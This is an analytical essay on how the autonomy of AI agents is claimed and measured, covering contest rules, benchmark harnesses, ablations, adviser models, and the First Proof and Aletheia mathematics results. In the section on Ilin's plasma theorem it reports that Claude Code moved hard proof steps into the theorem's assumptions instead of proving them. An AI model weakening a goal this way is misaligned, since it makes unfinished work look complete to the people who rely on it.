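1. It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some point in the past.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary.

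The larger model meets the first condition, since the small model consults it at every step, and it meets the second for as long as the connection holds. It meets the third only if the small model accepts every suggestion. The less the small model checks the advice, then, the stronger the case for counting the larger model as part of the agent. But in terms of self-government, unquestioning acceptance suggests that the agent has left its decisions to the larger model. These conclusions are compatible, because if the models form one system, that system may well make its own decisions even though the small model has very little to do with them.

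The fourth condition fails. The larger model composes its advice on the spot, so the small model can't have accepted it earlier.

A more serious problem is that somebody else owns the larger model. Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it. The owner of a rented model can retrain it, give it new instructions or close the account, and the small model might not detect the change. If the notebook's manufacturer could rewrite it overnight, it would be hard to keep calling it Otto's memory. Clark and Chalmers could reply that people can interfere with brains too, but that would be an assault on Otto, whereas a company that updates its own model is doing ordinary business. The objection doesn't apply to a downloaded copy of the larger model, because its publisher can't alter it.

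Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why another person couldn't fill the notebook's role, and suggested that this might happen in an unusually interdependent couple. So the larger model's ability to reason doesn't by itself rule out comparing it to the notebook.

Even someone who accepts their whole argument may want to know what Otto can remember without the notebook. A doctor testing this would ask him to put it away, and wouldn't have to settle whether the notebook was part of his mind.

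### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to draw a boundary for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which the winning team's leader co-wrote, describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction.

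The systems could, however, call commercial language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) barred teams from accessing their systems once the round opened and limited the systems' internet access to the competition's own server, the resources needed to build and test the software, and commercial models that the organisers had approved. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for these models, and submissions made after a system exceeded either budget did not count towards its score. The model budget was much smaller in the semifinal, at $100 per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

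DARPA required teams that wanted to use a model of their own to get approval at least seven days before the round, run the model on the contest's cloud computers, enable the organisers to reproduce it, and publish its weights. It did not impose these conditions on commercial models, whose weights stayed secret.

Whether an external model counted as part of the system therefore depended on the rule. Under the ban on human help, calling a commercial model was an ordinary part of a system's work, but the open-source rule treated the same model as outside the system because teams had to publish only what they had made for their entry. The budget limited use of the model much as it limited computing time.

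lkmidas (2025), a member of one of the finalist teams, writes that only two entities interact during a round, the competition's server and the team's system. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models in the final. Both descriptions are accurate. A query to a model is an interaction with another entity only if the model is outside the system.

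The systems found 54 of the 70 known flaws and repaired 43. They spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) credits "novel autonomous systems using AI" with this success, which is fair if "autonomous" means that nobody intervened, but not if it means self-sufficient. Fuzzing, the standard automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it crash. The finalists found 22 flaws that a fuzzing program missed in later tests, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language models.

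The teams could still be compared when the commercial models were counted as part of their systems, because every team could buy from the same approved list. Scores still varied widely, from 392.8 points for the winner, Team Atlanta, to 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 9.6 for the last-placed team. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of Team Atlanta's lead to its system's stability, since the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Only Team Atlanta's system kept scoring well throughout, so the ranking largely reflects the teams' own engineering. The ranking doesn't show how any of the systems would have done without the models.

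The rules also treated human help before the round differently from help during it. Before the round, people could help as much as they liked, except that DARPA banned "pre-baking", which meant building a model that worked like a lookup table from software projects to their flaws. Five teams gave their systems test inputs that they had collected from public databases. The organisers supplied the small programs through which the systems fed inputs to the software. Zhang and colleagues call the seven systems "fully autonomous", yet they list "full autonomy" among what the contest did not cover. By this they mean systems that can write those small programs themselves and handle software however its developers have set up its build.

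Another test, Agents' Last Exam, treated a second model as an outsider. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the test's leaderboard scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on only 113 of the 122 professional tasks, leaving out nine on which a fallback model had been used. This makes sense for a leaderboard that ranks models by name, but a customer who only wants the work done might prefer a score that includes the fallback.

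### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can raise the same problem without a second model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goal itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, showing that the same model scored 70.3% with a different harness. The higher score also cost less, at $4,100 compared with $24,200.

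ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

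OpenAI had argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its researchers noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out each game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation.

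ARC Prize had a good reason to use a minimal harness: it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build software for a particular test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained much of what the model needed for the known game.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contained no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accordingly ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy similarly lets outside entrants' systems call other companies' models only if those models are publicly and commercially available.

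Chollet's rule reverses the criterion of exclusive use. A component on general sale is acceptable, but one made only for this agent and this test is suspect, because its makers may have built the answers into it. DARPA likewise sets stricter conditions for custom models. This is probably the better rule for a fair contest, since rivals can also buy a component on general sale and nobody designed it around the questions.

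Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores depend on the harness as well as the model, since even the Standard harness affects what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. A buyer who will use OpenAI's own software should probably give more weight to the 100% score.

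Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a single column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The July score came from the official harness of the time, and the September score came from the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for building its launch around the higher number. The headline goes too far, because the score came from the harness and the model together.

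### What moving the line changes

A convention can settle what to call the thing that took a test, which entries compete with one another and what they may use. DARPA and ARC Prize both did this reasonably well. Entrants knew in advance which calls were allowed, without anyone having to decide what a system "really" is. The same kind of rule could cover entries that built on other companies' models in First Proof, a test in research mathematics.

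Whoever draws a boundary has to use it consistently, though. Suppose the example agent's developers announce that "our small model completed 60 tasks autonomously". The phrase "our small model" excludes the larger model, but if "autonomously" means "without outside help", the claim is true only if the larger model is part of the system. Each boundary is defensible, but using both in one sentence credits the small model with the larger one's work. The developers could call the combination autonomous, but they would then have to stop describing it as a small model.

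Calling the larger model a component or an adviser doesn't change what happened during the run. If the larger model worked out that the agent should look for the census tables, it did so under either label. The messages between the two models and the 60 finished tasks are also the same. The company that hosts the larger model can still withdraw it, and the label doesn't affect how many tasks the agent could then finish. Finding that number requires an ablation.

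## How much of the result comes from the tool or the other model

How much a search engine or a larger model adds to an agent's score is a factual question, even though where to draw the system boundary is partly a convention. The amount is irrelevant if autonomy means acting without human intervention, but it largely determines whether the example agent is self-sufficient.

### Ablation on the example agent

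Suppose the example agent's developers do an ablation, running their 100 tasks with and without each outside source, and get these hypothetical results.

| What the small model can use | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 7 |
| Web search only | 9 |
| The larger model only | 52 |
| Both | 60 |

The agent finishes 60 tasks with both search and the larger model, 52 without search, and 9 without the larger model. It therefore isn't self-sufficient on most of the tasks it can do.

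The larger model and search each add more to the score when the other is present, so these two losses, 51 and 8, can't be treated as their separate contributions. The losses add up to 59, but the two sources together raised the score by only 53, from 7 to 60. On its own, the larger model adds 45 to the small model's score and search adds 2, which makes only 47. Search adds 2 points without the larger model and 8 points with it, perhaps because the larger model is better at deciding what to search for.

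The usual solution is to average over the possible orders of adding the sources:

- If search comes first, it adds 2 (from 7 to 9), and the larger model then adds 51 (from 9 to 60).
- If the larger model comes first, it adds 45 (from 7 to 52), and search then adds 8 (from 52 to 60).

Search therefore contributes (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points on average, and the larger model contributes (51 + 45) / 2 = 48, which add up to the total of 53. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method gives each source half of the 6 points that the two produce only in combination. Because this equal split is a convention, though a reasonable one, the four original scores are more informative than the two averages.

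The number of combinations to test doubles with each added source. Five sources have 32 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) therefore uses a random sample of combinations to estimate how much each of an agent's tools contributes.

None of the four scores shows what the small model adds to the larger one. To find out, the developers could remove the small model and rerun the tasks with the larger model in a plain loop with web search. If the larger model finishes 55, the small model adds only 5 points.

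Even those 5 points are uncertain. Suppose the agent finished the same 55 tasks as the larger model and five more. If the two systems were equally good, the five tasks on which they differed would all favour the same system by chance one time in 16. If they differed on more tasks, a net lead of five would be even weaker evidence.

### Small models with stronger advisers

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system close to this example, in which a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, calls on much larger models such as GPT-5. One test was the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The basic tools included web search and a code interpreter.

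| Model in charge | What it could use | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to coordinate them | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | Nothing | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 |

The basic tools added 1.5 points to Qwen3-8B's score, and the other models added 25.9 more. GPT-5 with basic tools, the equivalent of the plain loop in the invented example, scored 35.1, so using it directly worked better than putting the untrained small model in charge. After training, the small model did slightly better than GPT-5 for less than a third of the cost. Training added 6.5 points, which are the small model's own contribution because it had the same tools and other models available before and after. It had become better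 at choosing which model to call and when.

The same basic tools raised Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points and GPT-5's by 11.7, so how much a tool such as search contributes depends on which model uses it. Access to other models lowered GPT-5's score from 35.1 to 21.2, because it tended to delegate the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker version of itself.

The exam's makers used a kind of ablation to choose its questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, checked these by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find on the web. GPT-5's gain from tools is therefore unlikely to come mainly from looking up answers.

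Those models date from 2025. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer pair. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it at most four times per task. A separate program, ARIA, learned from earlier runs when to ask for advice.

| Test | Smaller model alone (%) | With advice (%) | Larger model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 18.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 |
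| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 21.3 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5 | 93.3 | 98.3 |

The larger model working alone did best on all three tests. The reason to keep the smaller one was to save money. The software repairs cost $22.09 with the pair and $45.90 with the larger model alone.

On SWE-bench Verified, advice raised the smaller model's score by 30 points, but most of that gain depended on ARIA's timing. When Sowietzki and colleagues had the smaller model ask for advice at random moments, it scored only 28.0, although it consulted the adviser nearly as often (2.53 times per task on average, compared with 2.78). Asking at every opportunity, up to the same limit of four, gave 34.0, and raising the limit to ten gave 54.7.

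The number of consultations is thus a poor measure of both what an adviser contributes and how much a model needs help. In an experiment described in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. They sometimes consulted the expert even at the highest penalty, when a correct answer from the expert still left them with at most −0.5 points.

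Anthropic reports that its small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with its larger model Opus as adviser on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The pair's score was still 29% below that of the mid-sized model Sonnet working alone. In a separate coding test, Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus as adviser. That gain reflects two other differences as well as the advice, because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone and a special set of instructions only when it had the adviser. Anthropic sensibly advises its customers to test the smaller model alone, the pair, and the larger model alone. Developers have the most reason to skip the last test, because it may show that the smaller model adds nothing.

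An adviser's contribution also shrinks as the model it advises improves. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a model answers correctly after consulting others:

A(T) = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

Here T is how far the model can trust the best advice available, from 0 to 1. The model's chance of success is κ on its own, ρ with trustworthy advice, and κ − δ with unreliable advice. Consulting is worthwhile when A(T), the chance of success after consulting, is at least κ, or equivalently when T ≥ δ / (ρ − κ + δ). If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, a model that is right half the time by itself should consult when T is at least 0.2, and one that is right 80% of the time should consult when T is at least 0.5. *BaRe-Mem* calls answering without consultation "autonomous reasoning", so in this line of research an agent stops being autonomous when it asks another model for help, even if no person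 is involved.

### The answer key behind "self-correction"

Calls to an adviser appear in the harness's records, but an agent can also get help that goes unrecognized. The clearest example comes from early research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. Several studies had reported large gains, but in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key.

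Huang and colleagues examined a set-up in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then answers again, for up to two rounds. After each answer, the experimenters' software compares it with the correct one and stops the process if they match. The model never sees the answer key. The researchers also ran the procedure without this check, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, in per cent.

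| Test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Every score that had improved with the answer key fell without it. GPT-4 was more stable, but its GSM8K score also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. With the answer key, it had risen to 97.5%.

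A simple equation explains how a check that reveals so little can matter so much. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, splits the effect of revision into two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If Acc is the accuracy of the first answers, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − Acc) × recovery rate − Acc × harm rate

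If the process stops whenever an answer is correct, the harm rate is zero, so accuracy can't fall even if the model is bad at judging its own work.

On a multiple-choice test, the answer key also rules out options. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a rejected first answer leaves four. Suppose a program kept GPT-3.5's first answers and, whenever the key rejected one, picked at random from the options not yet tried. With two more attempts, it would correct half of the wrong answers and reach 87.9%. GPT-3.5's "self-correction" reached 89.7%, only 1.8 points better than guessing.

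Huang and colleagues found two other ways a comparison can exaggerate a contribution. The first is to give the assisted system more attempts. Having several copies of a model debate one another raised the score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but this took nine responses per question, and taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second is to start from a weak baseline. In a writing test, self-correction appeared to help until the researchers put the full instructions into the first request. The first attempts then scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The example agent's developers should likewise give the small model suitable instructions for working alone before concluding that it can finish only 9 tasks without the larger model.

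Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They classed set-ups that use correct answers as unrealistic, because nobody who already has the answers needs the model. They count feedback from people and stronger models, like correct answers, as oracle information. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training. The larger model that the example agent uses is also outside help, though it is more realistic than an answer key because it will still be available when customers use the agent.

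Newer models can improve some of their own answers without an oracle. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% on these, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had less room to improve, went from 97% to 100%. But in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its clues in about 99% of turns, whether or not they needed it, and did worse after revising.

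Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models are more mixed. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Training can also help. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to look for faults in its own proofs and fix them before submitting them. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore out of date as a general statement, but their method of removing the answer key and rerunning the test is still right.

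### A theorem about plasma

In March 2026, the mathematician Vasily Ilin used several AI systems to prove a new theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles, and to check the proof by computer. The theorem describes every smooth steady state of a standard set of plasma equations under certain conditions. In these states, the particles are spread evenly, their velocities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, there is no electric field, and the magnetic field is the same everywhere.

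*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how the work on a proof was divided. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language in a five-turn conversation. Claude Code then translated it into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and sent 220 smaller statements to Aristotle, a specialised theorem prover. Aristotle proved 111 of them and showed that another 28 were false. Lean checked the result. Ilin wrote no code, but sent Claude Code 229 prompts and spent about 50 hours supervising it over ten days.

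Gemini had two roles. It first produced the proof on which Claude Code based the entire formalization. The proof needed no mathematical corrections, and the project as carried out depended on it. Gemini later advised on planning decisions, such as how to represent the space in which the plasma moves. Ilin calls Gemini "excellent" in the first role and "useful but not essential" in the second, since Claude Code could often make such decisions without it.

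This is one person's judgement, not the result of an ablation. Nobody asked Claude Code to find the proof by itself, and it might have succeeded, since each of the techniques was already well known. The result of an ablation would also have depended on its timing. If Ilin had cut off Gemini on 1 March, the day after it finished the proof, the project would probably have ended in much the same way, and Gemini's contribution would have looked close to zero.

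Ilin's word "semi-autonomous" refers to human help and doesn't cover Gemini's contribution. He explains that the process is "not yet fully autonomous" because a person had to keep the theorem from being weakened. Claude Code tended to add difficult steps to the theorem's assumptions instead of proving them. By 4 March there were 42 assumptions, which Ilin's insistence eventually reduced to 12. A second mathematician, Sébastien Gouëzel, later noticed that one condition in the Lean version was stricter than Ilin had intended. Lean couldn't catch either problem because it checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is what its author meant.

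"Semi-autonomous" is a fair description of this work if it means acting with limited human intervention. It would be equally fair if Claude Code had found the proof itself, or if Gemini had also written the Lean code. To judge whether Claude Code is self-sufficient at this kind of work, a reader needs the list of roles in the first paragraph of Ilin's paper. According to that list, the central idea of the proof came from Gemini, another company's model.

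### Interactions, replacements and direction

Each part's contribution is harder to interpret when an agent has more parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an agent: tool use, planning instructions, memory, instructions to reason step by step, and a prompt to review its work. On HotpotQA, with a small Llama model, tool use contributed by far the most, adding an average of 0.177 to a score between 0 and 1, while planning instructions lowered the score by an average of 0.029. Over ten repetitions, the agent scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts.

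Adding the review prompt to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 in one comparison and raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. The prompt's effect thus depended on the model, and a developer who measured it with one model could draw the wrong conclusion about another. Still, for the small model, a formula that gave each part a fixed value accounted for about 92% of the variation between combinations. Such averages are useful as a summary, but they can't replace a test of the system that people will use.

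A large contribution also doesn't show that a part is irreplaceable, since a rival company's model might work just as well. Testers can check this by replacing parts instead of removing them, as *Who's the MVP?* (2025) does with an agent's default modules. When Su and colleagues gave their trained small model a different set of advisers, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, so the new advisers were at best a partial replacement.

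A simple prompt may be able to replace some of the help that a model gets from an adviser. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open models on the same errors in two forms, as a user's mistake and as the model's own. The models often corrected an error in the first form but missed it in the second. The paper calls this failure a blind spot and puts it at 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. An adviser that points out a mistake could therefore raise a small model's score considerably without supplying any knowledge it lacks. Developers would find this out only if they also tested the small model with a simple reminder to check its work.

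The size of a contribution also doesn't show which model directed the work. The larger model's 48 points would be the same whether the small model planned every task and asked narrow factual questions, or the larger model chose every step and the small model carried them out. To tell these cases apart, the developers would have to read the messages between the two models or give the small model bad advice and see how it responds.

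Sowietzki and colleagues found that when the smaller model and its adviser failed at a software repair, the main reason in 58% of cases was that the smaller model had received relevant advice and did not act on it. A model that does this keeps control of its work in at least a minimal sense, but it scores lower. The adviser's measured contribution also shrinks, even though its advice is just as good.

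## How autonomy was claimed and checked in research mathematics

First Proof is a series of tests that a group of mathematicians set up in 2026 to find out whether AI systems can solve research problems by themselves. Anyone could enter the first round, in February, and entrants themselves reported how much people had helped. The organisers then tightened the rules until they could exclude almost all human help during a run. Several of the systems they tested still relied on other companies' models for their mathematics.

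### Ten problems and a rule about human ideas

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research to learn whether AI systems could solve such questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They had already proved an answer to each in roughly five pages or less, but had not posted the proofs online. They encrypted the answers and released them about a week later, on 13 February.

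The systems could search the internet freely, which usually makes it hard to tell whether a system has solved a problem or found somebody else's solution. The mathematicians therefore tried to choose problems whose solutions were not online, and mostly succeeded. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports two exceptions: a proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed, and an archived web page contained a sketch of a proof for the first. The AI systems the organisers tried couldn't fill the gaps in the sketch.

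According to the project's website, a solution counted only if an AI model produced the proof "in an autonomous way", without relying on people for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. This treats autonomy as acting without human intervention, but excludes only mathematical help. The rule didn't mention other models, so a system that got every idea from another company's model would have satisfied it.

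The organisers didn't enforce the rule. They asked entrants to share complete transcripts if possible, but they didn't run the systems or formally grade the proofs. In their own trials, they gave each publicly available model one attempt per question. They didn't discuss the answers with the models because they wanted a clear protocol, though they expected that discussion would have produced better answers. The models solved only the ninth and tenth problems.

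### Aletheia's two runs

Google DeepMind tried the problems with Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on its Gemini models. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that it solved six of the ten and returned no solution to the other four. The experts they consulted were unanimous on five of the six. On the sixth, Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted the proof. None of the seven found an error, but most thought parts of the proof were vague, and they disagreed about whether it met the team's standard of "publishable after minor revisions".

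Feng, Jung and colleagues found that the rule left two questions open. The first was whether a reviewer may ask the system to clarify a technical point. They thought the result might still count as autonomous if the team published the full transcript and observers agreed that the reviewer had contributed no mathematical ideas. But at this level it takes an expert to notice which point is weak, so an expert would still be involved.

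The second question was whether experts may choose the best of several attempts. The team read the rules as allowing this, but warned that choosing this way could give a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do.

The team avoided the first problem completely by pasting in the questions unchanged and never asking the system to explain or elaborate. On this basis, they claim autonomy "in the strictest sense" for how the proofs were generated. They did not fully avoid the second problem, because they ran two versions of Aletheia on different base models and chose one "preferred solution" per problem, a choice they acknowledge drew on their own expertise.

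| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Version A solved four problems and version B solved five. Choosing between them at random would have given 4.5 on average, so the experts' choices accounted for about 1.5 of the six solved. Readers can calculate this because the team published both sets of results.

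The paper is stricter about selection in another case. Two of its authors obtained a solution to Problem 10 from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a publicly available system, by sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. The paper calls this "not strictly autonomous". The cases differ because the two authors assembled a proof from pieces, whereas designating preferred solutions left every proof intact. In both cases, though, experts decided which output would count.

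A model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, also checked Aletheia's answers. It had instructions to act as a journal's peer reviewer and to write up any correct solution to a professional standard. It rejected one attempt at Problem 3 and judged version A's answers to Problems 5 and 7 fixable, and the system revised those two automatically. Version A's answer to Problem 5 was Aletheia's only correct one for that problem. The rule barred human experts from repairing the answer's mathematics but allowed a model to do so.

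### OpenAI's "limited human supervision"

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it estimates that at least five of the resulting proofs have a high chance of being correct. It had initially included a sixth, for Problem 2, but came to believe that proof was wrong.

According to OpenAI, its staff ran the model "with limited human supervision". They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After expert feedback, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI acknowledges that this was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

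The suggestions to retry a strategy are the hardest part to judge. The strategies came from the model, so the staff may not have supplied any mathematical ideas. But recognising which of several unfinished attempts is promising takes mathematical judgement, and a supervisor who tells a student to go back to her second idea has helped her. Such a suggestion could easily count as helping the model to isolate the core of the problem, which the rule also excluded.

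Others criticised OpenAI's human input. Scientific American noted that the rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked how, once people were involved, anyone could judge how much of the work was the AI's. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Tamara Kolda, another organiser, describes OpenAI's human input as "strictly against the rules of the project".

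Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that OpenAI had, by its own admission, used "undisclosed human guidance". That is only partly fair, because OpenAI disclosed what kinds of guidance it gave, though not the guidance itself. Instead of full transcripts, it published prompts and examples meant to simulate its exchanges with the model. Its statement also named a second model that helped, which the rule didn't require.

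### Levels H, C and A and the interaction card

In Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) argue that misleading claims about AI and mathematics spread easily because so few people can check them. They propose describing human help with three levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who produced the core mathematics |
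|---|---|---|
| H | Primarily human | People, with at most minor or auxiliary help from AI |
| C | Human-AI collaboration | Both, each in an essential way |
| A | Essentially autonomous | AI, without any essential human intervention |

The levels apply to results rather than systems, and Aletheia has contributed to results at all three. It calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, without human intervention, so the paper on them is Level A. In a project on inequalities about networks, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof, so the result is Level C. A paper on the running time of certain algorithms is Level H because its human authors could have supplied Aletheia's part themselves. A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates mathematical significance. The eigenweights paper is A2, meaning it is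 essentially autonomous and good enough to publish in a research journal.

The team also proposes a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table that lists what people asked or contributed and how the AI responded. The card for the eigenweights paper has three requests, each for a different type of algebraic group, and three correct answers. It links to the full prompts and outputs.

Neither the levels nor the card measures reliance on tools or other models. A proof whose core is entirely AI-generated is Level A whether it came from one model or from five models owned by different companies. The card names the AI system that answers each request from a person, but it has no row for anything an agent calls by itself. The card for First Proof, for instance, lists Aletheia and then Gemini 3 Deep Think because the team prompted each of them. If the invented agent from the first section had a card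 for its census question, the card would show one question from a person and one answer from the agent, but not the larger model that advised the agent at every step.

This gap reflects the purpose of the levels. Feng, Trinh and colleagues consulted mathematicians who wanted openness about the role of AI, and hold that only people can be accountable for a paper's contents. The level and the card show whether a human mathematician had the key idea, but not whether Aletheia needed Google Search.

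### What Aletheia relied on

Aletheia has three main parts, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues call subagents. A Generator proposes a solution, a Verifier looks for mistakes, and a Reviser corrects them. This repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Each subagent separately calls a Gemini base model. Aletheia can also use Google Search, browse the web and run Python code. The models, the harness and the search engine all belong to Google, so no other AI company's model contributed to the results.

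Without tools, the underlying model often invented references, such as a paper with a made-up title. Internet access alone didn't solve this. After the team trained the model extensively to use search, obvious inventions became much rarer. The remaining errors were subtler, such as citing a real paper for a result it doesn't contain. Access to Python made little difference, apparently because the model was already good at the calculations.

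In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. Mathematicians could grade 200 of its proposed solutions. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The team then gave those 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model as Aletheia and about twice as much computing per problem. It solved eight of them.

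| What Aletheia did | Problems | Deep Think also solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the first known solution to all or part of the problem | 4 | 3 |
| Rediscovered a solution that was already in the literature | 4 | 4 |
| Found that the literature already contained an explicit solution | 5 | 1 |

On four of the five problems that separate the two systems, Aletheia found existing work. Deep Think did almost as well on the problems that required a system to produce its own argument. It is unclear from the description of the comparison whether Deep Think had access to search. If it didn't, search rather than the three-part design could account for most of Aletheia's lead.

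The comparison also favours Aletheia because it covers only problems that Aletheia had already solved, so Deep Think had no chance to solve one that Aletheia had missed. Deep Think also explores several lines of thought in parallel, so it is more than a bare base model. The comparison therefore shows roughly what one of Google's systems added to another, not what Gemini could do without a harness.

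The team also gave Deep Think the requests behind its research papers. With a similar amount of computing overall, Deep Think failed all three requests for the eigenweight paper, the one the team rates both essentially autonomous and publishable. Aletheia's success on that paper apparently depended on its harness or its tools.

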